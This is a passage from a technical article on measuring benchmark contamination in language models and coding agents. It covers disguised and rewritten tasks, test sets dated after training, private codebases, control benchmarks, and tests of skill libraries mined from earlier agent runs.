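| Items from domains absent from the corpus | Familiarity with the subject matter | The same question format, and skills that apply in any domain |

Holding out by date and holding out by source are separate choices. A bug reported last week may come from a famous repository whose older code is in the training data, and a company's private code may be absent from the training data even if the bug is ten years old. A later date protects a test only if the model can't look up the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines agents that come across benchmark material on the web during the test.

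### Rewritten versions of familiar tests

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. If a model scores much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, it may have memorised some GSM8K answers.

MaxxBench applies a similar idea to coding agents. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could mean that the original tasks were in the models' training data. But changing a requirement can also make a task harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

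To separate them, an evaluator can make the same kind of change to items the model cannot have seen:

effect of familiarity ≈ drop on old items − drop on new items

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, made this comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open source Python repositories. They disguised each task in four ways:

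1. They reworded the description of the problem.
2. They renamed the repository's own files, classes and functions. For example, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite".
3. They changed the order of definitions within files.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug so that it behaved the same, bug included.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
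| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

*Percentage of tasks solved, with drops in percentage points.*

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most 2.0. An evaluator who only reworded the descriptions would have missed most of the effect.

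Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks dated after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, so under the formula, the whole 11.2-point drop on SWE-bench Verified counts as an effect of familiarity.

However, 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be about five tasks, which could go undetected because of random variation in a sample this small. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. The disguise raised it by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones, and most of the extra steps on the old tasks were spent finding the relevant code.

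This familiarity is useful to people who work on Django, one of the 12 repositories, so the original score is misleading only as a measure of how well the model handles code it wasn't trained on.

### Tests dated after training

The new tasks in that experiment came from SWE-rebench, which continually collects recent tasks from GitHub. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) similarly tests base models on how well they predict newly published text. The earlier comparison of MATH-500 with LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5 is an example of holding out by date in mathematics.

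Later items may be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself measure overlap. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on 110 recent tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. The renaming used to disguise the Verified tasks accounted for at most about 11 of those points. The rest could come from harder tasks or from memorised fixes that the model could still apply despite the renaming.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly. It tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, and compares their performance on findings from before and after each model's training cutoff at the same level of difficulty. Agents did not do consistently better on the older findings. The paper cautions that the groups are small and the cutoff dates approximate, so the result only makes a strong contamination effect less likely.

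The way evaluators plot scores by date can also hide a drop. *InteractBench* (2026), a test of competitive programming, reports each model's average on all problems released in or after year Y, for successive values of Y. None of the six models showed a sudden change, but this kind of average can smooth out a large one. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems from each year from 2020 to 2025, and a model solves 80% of those from before 2024 and 50% of the later ones. Its average falls gradually as Y moves from 2020 to 2024, from 70% to 68%, 65%, 60% and then 50%, even though its score on each year's problems drops by 30 points between 2023 and 2024.

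| Starting year | Accuracy in that year | Average from that year on |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80 | 70 |
| 2021 | 80 | 68 |
| 2022 | 80 | 65 |
| 2023 | 80 | 60 |
| 2024 | 50 | 50 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 |

*Invented figures, in percent.*

A sudden 30-point drop appears as a gradual decline over four years. Plotting each year separately would show the drop, but each point would be based on fewer problems.

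### Code from unused repositories

Using a recent task from an old repository doesn't remove what the model already knows about that repository. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried to measure the effect of knowing the task separately from the effect of knowing the repository. They gave ten models the name of a repository and the description of a problem, but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. The table shows averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results.

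| Source of the problems | All problems | Problems that don't mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67 | 59 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64 | 57 |
| Later problems, same repositories | 50 | 39 |
| Other popular repositories | 50 | 37 |

*Percentage of correct file paths.*

Accuracy was about 14 points lower on later problems from the same repositories than on the other SWE-bench tasks. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models memorised individual tasks and also overfitted to the 12 SWE-bench repositories. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second, because accuracy on the later problems was about the same as on problems from other repositories.

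The comparison has two weaknesses. Most of the later problems date from after SWE-bench was assembled, but some could still predate the models' training. The other repositories, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, were also chosen because they are popular and probably in the training data. Testing models on unfamiliar code requires repositories they have never seen, usually private ones.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, bought such code from startups. Their benchmark has three parts:

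- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 open source repositories.
- **Held-out:** 858 similar tasks from 12 other open source repositories, which the developers keep private to check for overfitting later.
- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from 18 private codebases.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
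| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |

*Percentage of tasks solved, with drops in percentage points.*

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating business code. The models' familiarity with the public repositories could also contribute, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Scores on the held-out tasks would help, because those tasks resemble the public ones but come from other repositories. A drop from public to held-out tasks would suggest overfitting to the public set. A further drop on commercial tasks would reflect harder code or the models' general knowledge of open source projects.

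Differences in test conditions can have a larger effect on scores than overlap does. A table published by Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones, a gap of 26.9 points. But GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort on the public tasks and at medium effort on the commercial ones, and the run settings also differed. The more closely matched comparison in the table above gives a drop of 8.4 points.

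Faulty tests complicate the comparison further because they can make the effect of overlap larger. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required the parameter `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A more capable model without this memory could fail the task.

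OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better programming.

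DeepSWE addresses some of these problems. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are newly written, their solutions never entered the public repositories, and the tests check what a program does instead of how it is written. Agents have no internet access. But the tasks use 91 open source repositories, so the models may still have been trained on the surrounding code.

### A later date in a familiar domain

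The clearest attempt to test whether familiarity with a domain still helps on test data from a later date used time-series forecasters, not language models. These programs predict how a series of measurements will continue. A pretrained forecaster learns from a large collection of series and then predicts new ones without further training.

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 forecasting methods on seven groups of time series from five domains. Four are classical statistical methods, three are models trained separately on each dataset, and six are pretrained models. Each method received data up to 1 January 2026 and predicted the values that followed. All the pretrained models were released before that date, so none could have trained on the values they had to predict.

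The main measure of error was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the earlier data

A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. A lower MASE is better. The table shows how much lower the best pretrained model's error was, first compared with the best classical method and then with the best method without pretraining. Methods without pretraining include the models trained on each dataset. The last column is computed from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results.

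| Group | Against the best classical method | Against the best method without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews, daily | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Wikipedia pageviews, weekly | 28.4 | 10.7 |
| Wikipedia pageviews, monthly | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| Electricity, hourly | −10.6 | −10.6 |
| Exchange rates, daily | No significant difference | No significant difference |

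*Reduction in MASE, in percent.*

The largest advantage, 28.4% on weekly pageviews, falls to about 11% when the baseline is an LSTM, a type of neural network, trained on those pageviews (a MASE of 1.073 against 1.202). But the advantage on Wikipedia is still 11% to 21%, compared with less than 5% in every other group.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first looked for an explanation in the series themselves, measuring how strongly each group repeats over a season and how irregular it is. Weekly pageviews and exchange rates were almost identical on both measures, yet pretrained models had their largest advantage on the pageviews and none on the exchange rates.

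The developers of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families, describe its training corpus as mostly Wikipedia pageviews, with around 100 billion data points up to late 2023. The test data are later but of the same kind. To see whether this similarity mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series and compared TimesFM with Chronos, another pretrained family. TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on the other 754.

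All six models predicted the same series, so differences in difficulty can't directly explain why one family did better, and chance is unlikely to explain it (p < 10⁻⁵). Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test date prevents a model from memorising the test values but does not remove its familiarity with the domain.

The effect is modest, with a rank-biserial correlation of −0.13. In a randomly chosen pair of one Wikipedia series and one non-Wikipedia series, TimesFM's advantage over Chronos is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

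The pattern also varies within Wikipedia. In the ranking of all 13 methods, TimesFM models were on average 1.3 places ahead of Chronos models on daily pageviews and 0.9 on weekly ones, but only 0.3 on monthly ones. The monthly lead is smaller than their 0.4 lead on air quality, even though the TimesFM corpus includes monthly pageviews. Moirai-2, which belongs to neither family, had the best average rank on monthly pageviews.

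Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the result as an association, since it rests on one corpus and one matching domain. TimesFM could forecast pageviews better because of its design. The comparison also assumes that Chronos was trained on much less Wikipedia data. A stronger test would be to train the same model on two corpora, one with pageviews and one without, much as the BETR experiments did with web text for language models.

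Moghadasi and Ghaderi call for benchmarks that group their domains by whether each model's training corpus includes them. Developers would need to disclose more about their training data to make this possible. Domains missing from a language model's corpus are also hard to find because web text covers almost every subject. If the corpus is open, an evaluator can at least look for subjects that are rare in it and compare gains on rare and common ones. New private material is usually the closest substitute when the corpus is closed.

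### Choosing a control benchmark

Few developers can build a new test from unused sources for every claim. They can often use an existing benchmark as a control, as in the earlier method of splitting a gain into three parts. A control should test the same ability, come from a different source, and leave room for scores to rise or fall. An evaluator can choose one as follows:

1. **Write down the claim and the ability it refers to.** A control for logic puzzles should require similar reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues used ARC-Challenge as the control for ZebraLogic, and acknowledge that it tests science questions instead.
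2. **Trace where the items come from.** A different name doesn't guarantee a different source. HumanEval+, for instance, uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests.
3. **Check whether the model already knows the control.** The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends looking for a benchmark's source material and similar data in common training corpora, as well as for the items themselves.
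4. **Score the model before the new training.** The result should be well above guessing, unlike in the murder mystery experiment, and far enough below the maximum for the expected gain to fit.
5. **Calculate the smallest gain the control can detect.** More items may be necessary.
6. **Confirm that the control responds to the ability.** A model known to be stronger should score higher, or training on the control's own practice questions should raise the score. If neither happens, a flat score after the new training isn't evidence that the gain failed to transfer.
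7. **Fix the choice and the test conditions before seeing the results.** Otherwise, a developer could try several controls and report the most favourable one.

HumanEval, the usual control for MBPP, shows why the check in step 3 matters. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question, then counting the other test items that appeared in full with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. HumanEval is therefore useless as an unseen control for the first two models. It may be usable for the other two, although a model can fail to reproduce items it was trained on.

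For step 5, suppose a control has n items and the model scores p before and after training. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With HumanEval's 164 problems and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a gain would have to be about 11 points to stand out clearly. Detecting a 5-point gain would take roughly 800 items. Using the same items both times usually lowers these figures, because items tend to stay easy or hard for the model.

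Guessing also shrinks gains in the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest correctly at rate c, its score is k + (1 − k)c. Raising k by 10 points raises the score by 10(1 − c) points, which is 7.5 with four answer options and 5 with two. Tests without answer options avoid this problem.

A control's suitability also depends on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but 0% on DeepSWE, and suggests that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop could equally come from DeepSWE's harder tasks. Because Haiku scored zero, it could also improve considerably before its DeepSWE score changed. GPT-5.4-mini scored 24% on DeepSWE, so the benchmark could show a gain or a loss for that model.

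The result is easier to interpret with two controls, such as one with new items from the benchmark's own source and one that tests the same ability with items from an unused source. If the model improves on the first but not the second, and both are sensitive enough to show a gain of that size, the gain probably depends on familiarity with the source.

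## Testing agents whose skills were mined from similar tasks

An agent reads its library of mined skills during the test, so decontaminating the model's training data doesn't remove overlap between the library and the test tasks. If the skills came from similar tasks, the agent may succeed mainly because it has a close example to follow.

### From past runs to a library

Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a commercial service that builds such libraries. The work has four main steps:

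1. **Collect.** The service records an agent's attempts at tasks, including its actions, their results, and whether an outside check confirmed success.
2. **Extract.** A language model writes procedures based on the confirmed successes and replaces names and other specific values with placeholders. A separate model step checks each claim against the recorded events.
3. **Store.** Automatic scans look for leftover personal data and malicious instructions. Procedures that pass go into the library with a name, a description and conditions for use.
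4. **Retrieve.** During a new task, the agent searches the descriptions and opens the procedures that look relevant.

Chalef and colleagues call each stored procedure a skill. One skill, from a simulated household, lists the steps for cooling an item and putting it somewhere: find the item, take it to a cooling appliance, open the appliance, cool the item and carry it to its destination. The skill works for any item and destination.

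A single entry in a skill library can give an agent most of the solution because the agent searches for the closest precedent, whereas one close example among millions in training may hardly affect the model. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an extreme case, an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites. After a successful run, the system compiles the agent's actions into a small program and replays it when a similar request arrives, without calling a language model at each step. A program recorded while adding one contact to a phone can add another by filling in a different name and number.

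An evaluator with access to a skill library can measure an entry's effect by deleting it and running the same agent again, whereas measuring the effect of a training example requires training another model.

### What excluding the test tasks leaves open

The usual defence is to ensure that no mined task is also a test task. This prevents the agent from looking up its own earlier solution, but the two sets of tasks can still have a lot in common.

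| What they share | How it can help |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent already knows where a database keeps its records or which application has the right menu |
| Tools | The library gives the names and correct use of tools that a new agent would have to find |
| Rules | One company policy decides the answer in both the mined cases and the test cases |
| Template | Only the names and amounts differ between a mined task and a test task |
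| Grader | The library keeps procedures that satisfied the same checker, including any that exploit its quirks |

The tools row applies to τ³-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated bank customers. The benchmark leaves some tools off the agent's list, and the agent has to find their names in a collection of documents. Each name ends in a number that nobody could guess. The skills that Chalef and colleagues tested include these names, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing a name from that of knowing the procedure.

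Chalef and colleagues used the benchmarks' own checkers to decide which runs counted as successes. PreAct also uses the benchmark's evaluator, and stores a program only if it passes when rerun from a clean start. Checking a procedure before storing it is sensible, but doing so with the benchmark's own grader also adapts the library to the test's definition of success.

Checking a skill library for novelty may not reveal overlap with the test, because a skill can be missing from every public collection and still match a test task. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a library of 286 skills mined from 394 scientific resources. The library's developers searched existing skill collections and discarded skills that were already there.

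### Skills compiled from a stronger model's successes

In their main experiments, Chalef and colleagues deliberately used the same tasks for mining and testing. A strong teacher model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task, and the service compiled skills from the attempts that passed. Three weaker models then tried the tasks with and without the skills. This setup resembles a business paying for an expensive model once and then using a cheaper one to repeat the work.

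Pass rates rose in all 26 combinations of benchmark, model and reasoning effort, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The table splits the gains by how closely the library matched the task. AppWorld tests agents that write code to control everyday applications, and includes each scenario in three variants with different values. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents do office work such as scheduling and customer service under written policies.

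| Benchmark | Closer match | Gain | More distant match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench | Teacher passed all four attempts | 17.0 | Teacher never passed | 0.6 |
| AppWorld | A skill cites the teacher's run on this task | 5.9 to 22.2 | Skills cite only other variants of the scenario | −1.4 to 2.1, and 9.0 in one case |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Teacher passed | 11.0 to 18.2 | Teacher failed | 2.0 to 5.6 |

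*Gains in percentage points. The ranges cover different models and levels of reasoning effort.*

Agents with the library also had a longer prompt and an extra tool for opening skills. Chalef and colleagues argue that these differences were the same for every task, so the uneven gains point to the content of the skills. Their argument is reasonable, but the tasks the teacher failed are also harder, and a weaker model might fail them even with good instructions.

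The AppWorld split is less open to this objection because variants of a scenario usually need similar steps, but skills from one variant helped little on the others. The models may already have solved most of the other variants without help, leaving little room for improvement. Some skills may also have been too specific. In one scenario, one variant asked for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded" and another for songs "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one of these rules, and two of the nine model and effort combinations did worse on the scenario with skills than without.

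### Why the own-task comparison isn't causal

Chalef and colleagues also compared pass rates on EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks according to which skills the agent had opened. Agents that opened the skill from their own task passed 62.6% to 83.3% of the time, depending on the model and effort. Agents that opened only other skills passed 28.3% to 47.2% of the time.

A doubled pass rate among agents that opened their own task's skill could reflect easier tasks rather than the skill's effect, because only tasks that the teacher solved can have a skill of their own, and those tasks are easier. Suppose the library had no effect, and the weaker models passed 70% of the tasks the teacher solved and 35% of the rest. Agents that opened their own task's skill would still have twice the pass rate. Chalef and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive.

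Comparing attempts at the same tasks with and without the library controls for difficulty. For tasks the teacher had solved, the difference is the 11.0 to 18.2 points shown in the table, about half or less of the roughly 35-point gap between the two groups of attempts. That difference still combines the effect of the task's own skill with the effect of every other skill in the library. A third run, with only the task's own skill removed, would be needed to separate them.

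### The held-out splits

In an earlier experiment on EnterpriseOps-Gym, the service compiled skills from some tasks and the researchers tested models on 152 others. Four combinations of model and conditions gained 3.9 to 5.3 points, with confidence intervals above zero, while the intervals for the rest included zero. The corresponding gains in the main experiment, where compilation and testing shared tasks, were 8.4 to 11.4 points. Less than half of the benefit seems to carry over to other tasks, and the true share is probably lower than these four best results suggest. The held-out tasks also came from the same benchmark, so agents could still benefit from skills about its tools and policies.

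The other held-out test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, served as both teacher and student. The service compiled 22 skills from the model's attempts at 204 training games. The model's score on 134 test games, set in rooms that no training game used, rose from 42.8% to 75.4%.

This is good evidence that the skills work in new rooms, but the test games had the same six types of task as the training games. The starting score was also low because the prompt for every game included a worked example of putting an object somewhere, even when the task was to heat or clean something. When the researchers gave the model an example of the right type, it scored 74.6% without any skills, so one suitable example helped about as much as the whole library. Adding the library to that example raised the score by another 8.2 points, which is a better estimate of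 the library's value to an agent that already has relevant instructions.

Gains were smaller in rooms that the training games had used, at 16.4 points with the unsuitable example and 1.7 with the suitable one. Familiar rooms therefore don't explain the result, though a higher starting score there may have left less to gain.

### Earlier runs on the same benchmark

Reports don't always make it obvious that the library and the test used the same tasks. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's experience could help another. For each task it attempts, their agent stores a record containing the apparent goal, a condensed script of what it did, and a value reflecting how useful the record later proved. When a new task arrives, the software finds records with similar goals and adds them to the agent's prompt.

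A new agent received records from earlier runs of the OneMillion Benchmark, which covers five professional fields, and then took the same benchmark. It averaged 48.4, compared with 20.6 for an agent without the records. Gains ranged from 22.1 points in law to 32.7 in healthcare.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, each round covers the full set of tasks, and they describe no step that removes the test tasks from the records. The new agent therefore probably had records of the tasks it was tested on. Nie and colleagues take the gains across fields as evidence that the records capture reusable strategies rather than shortcuts for particular fields. But if every task has its own record, gains should appear in every field whether or not any strategy transfers. They acknowledge that the experiment shows transfer only within a benchmark.

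The same question applies to the result on SWE-bench Verified, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 82.6% for one model and from 60.8% to 83.0% for another. The agents attempted the same 500 software repairs 15 times with the first model and 12 times with the second, and the higher figures are the best scores from each series. The gains show that an agent can improve at a fixed list of tasks. Building the records from 250 repairs and testing on the other 250 would show how much the agent had learned about software repair in general.

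A skill library may not raise an agent's score, even on the same tasks the skills came from. In *EvoClawBench* by Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), an agent attempts a task, receives a summary that includes grading details, writes skills and then starts the same task afresh. With one agent program, MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 77.8% to 1.0%.

Peng and colleagues attribute most declines to the quality and fit of the skills. That can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the model produced no skills in that condition, so something else in the procedure must have failed. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this technical failure for evidence that precedents are harmful.

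### Similar tasks can help or mislead

An agent can do worse with a skill that nearly matches its task than with no matching skill. Li built a PreAct library from six tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, and applied it to 30 other OSWorld tasks. Over three runs, the agent solved 21, 15 and 14 of them, an average of 55.6%. Without the library, it solved about 20, or 67%, in a single run.

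The 11-point difference is weak evidence of harm, since one of the three runs with the library beat the run without it. One failure in the logs is a more concrete reason for concern. The software chose a program for the Chrome browser when the task involved the email program Thunderbird, apparently because both descriptions included the words "open" and "message". The replay failed, and the agent had used up some of its allowance before it could properly start the task.

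In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined similarity more systematically, although they trained a model's weights instead of giving it a library. They generated tasks that involve several online services, such as booking a flight and then a restaurant near the hotel. They then tested the trained models on four outside benchmarks and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each test instruction and the closest training instruction.

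Yu and colleagues divided the test tasks into four groups by how similar their instructions were to those in training. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on average even in the least similar group of every benchmark, and gains didn't rise steadily with similarity. This counts against the idea that the models only learned to handle requests worded like those in training. Yu and colleagues caution that a task with unfamiliar instructions may still take place in a familiar environment.

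In a separate test, all the services were familiar, but some pairs of services had never appeared together in training.

| Model size | Gain on familiar pairs | Gain on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

*Gain in tasks completed, in percentage points, with 150 tasks in each group.*

Most of the gain carried over to new pairs, but all three models gained less on them. With only 150 tasks per group, the differences are uncertain. Still, they suggest a measure of closeness should record which services two tasks share, because the wording of the instructions may not reveal this overlap.

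### Deciding in advance what should transfer

Most of these studies took an existing benchmark and then looked for similarities between its tasks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPevo* that a gain on a training-test split made this way is hard to attribute to any particular cause. For their own benchmark, they specify how the training and test tasks are connected before anyone writes them.

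GDPevo has 24 groups of tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has one simulated business environment, five training tasks and five test tasks. An automated process breaks the business's procedures into small rules that a model couldn't know from general knowledge, such as which sponsors have priority or which companies are on a blacklist. A table specifies which rules each task uses. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might need both the priority rule and the blacklist rule, which no training task used together.

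The agents wrote a skill file from the training tasks and their correct answers, then attempted the test tasks. Without training, they scored 44% to 51%. The skill files raised their scores by 5.2 to 16.4 points. A model given all the rules, plus the training questions and answers, scored 91.6%, so the agents had either missed many of the rules or failed to apply them.

The size of the gain depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a group only if a trial agent improved by about 10 to 30 points after training, which excluded groups where training didn't help. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how much agents learn from experience in general.

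The design also includes a control condition in which agents explore the environment and see the training tasks but receive no answers or scores. Any gain in this condition comes from familiarity with the environment and task format, and from any rules the agents infer on their own. Comparing it with the gain when agents receive correct answers shows how much the answers add.

Zhou and colleagues also tested skills in fields other than the ones they came from, using one group of tasks each from customer management, business planning and finance. Skills drawn from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six transfers between fields, by as much as 5.0 points. Skills drawn from the agents' own attempts and scores did better, helping in half of the transfers and losing at most 1.0 point in the others. Each result comes from only five test tasks, each run three times, so the comparison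 is preliminary.

### Public solutions from the same website

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, is an obvious source for a skill library because many entrants publish their solutions. It is also the source of the 75 past competitions in the *MLE-bench* test. The *MLE-bench* report (2024) warns that models may already have trained on the competition descriptions, solutions and even the test data.

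Developers sometimes also reproduce the test's format. The training data for *K2-Horizon* include Kaggle competitions converted into tasks with the same data layout, submission method and workflow as MLE-bench. A model can learn the format and workflow of such a test from competitions that aren't in it.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) has the most explicit exclusion rule for a Kaggle library. Its mining agent reads the data, leading solutions and write-ups of past competitions and turns them into advice. A competition can be a source only if it doesn't descend from the target competition. The mining agent never has the target task in its files, and the agent under test has no web search. For advice about a whole field, the mining agent drops anything specific to one competition.

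This rule still allows earlier editions of a recurring competition. An agent that predicts this year's college basketball tournament can read advice from previous years' winners, as a human entrant would. That is fair if the evaluator claims that the system helps people enter Kaggle competitions, but an evaluator who claims that it handles unfamiliar data science problems should also report scores that exclude recurring competitions.

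Researchers can also check what the agent produces. For *MLE-STAR* (2025), they had an LLM judge compare the agent's solutions with 25 leading discussion posts from seven competitions. The judge found all 75 pairs sufficiently different. But they had told it to assess whether the solution simply copied the post, so an agent could pass by taking the winning idea from a post and writing new code.

Test answers can also leak through shared files. Kaggle doesn't release its official test labels, so MLE-bench may build a test set from part of a competition's public training data. *CoMind* (2025) points out that public datasets and trained models on Kaggle may already include that part. Excluding the competition's solutions wouldn't remove these files. CoMind's developers also entered eight ongoing competitions, before anyone had published a final winning solution.

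Some developers accept the overlap and limit what they compare. *AgentGA* (2026) tests different agent systems with the same underlying model, so that each starts with the same knowledge of Kaggle. It notes that one system may still draw out that knowledge better than another, and that nobody has measured this effect.

### Testing a mined library

An evaluator who can edit the library can measure how much of a gain depends on close precedents:

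1. **Log what the agent retrieves.** Record every entry that the agent opens or that the software adds to its prompt, and trace each one back to the runs or documents it came from. The list may be short enough to read. An analysis in *AutoMind* (2025), a study of a data science agent, covers five retrieved solutions for each of 15 tasks, or 75 in all.

2. **Score each entry by its distance from the task.** Start with its origin: the same task, a variant of it, another task in the same environment, or a different environment. Text similarity can then rank the entries within each group. Compare the stored procedures as well as the task descriptions, since the audit of terminal tasks described earlier left out the recordings that the model trained on.

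3. **Remove the nearest entries and run the agent again.** For task i, let s(i, L) be the score with the full library L, and let N(i) be the entries nearest to that task. With n tasks, the part of the gain that depends on the nearest entries is:

   (1/n) Σ [s(i, L) − s(i, L without N(i))]

4. **Repeat with a wider exclusion each time.** The differences between successive runs split the gain by closeness, as in this invented example:

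| Library | Tasks solved | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | |
| Without entries from the same task | 52 | 8 |
| Also without variants of the task | 47 | 5 |
| Also without the same environment | 42 | 5 |
| No library | 40 | 2 |

*Tasks solved in percent, losses in percentage points.*

The library raises the score by 20 points, but by only 2 when the agent has no material from the environment. Every row uses the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern, though they could explain the gap between own-task and other skills.

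If several entries in the library are nearly identical, deleting one will make no difference, because the agent will retrieve another. If an entry combines several runs, the evaluator should rebuild it without the excluded run. Replacing deleted entries with irrelevant ones of similar length keeps the library the same size, so a shorter prompt doesn't affect the result.

The runs also need enough tasks. Suppose that removing the nearest entries changes 15% of all tasks from passes to failures and 5% from failures to passes. The loss is 10 points, and with 150 tasks its standard error is √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/150), or about 3.6 points. Running each task several times would reduce the part of the error that comes from how the agent's results vary between runs of the same task.

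5. **Test an environment that nobody mined.** With EnterpriseOps-Gym, for example, an evaluator could build the library from seven of the eight domains, test on the eighth, and repeat until each domain has been the test. The new environment should have its own tools and rules, since a renamed copy of a mined one would still favour the library. The score to compare with is that of the same agent without a library. If the library lowers it, as most of the transfers between fields did in GDPevo when the skills came from correct answers, the developer has a reason to switch the library off in unfamiliar environments.
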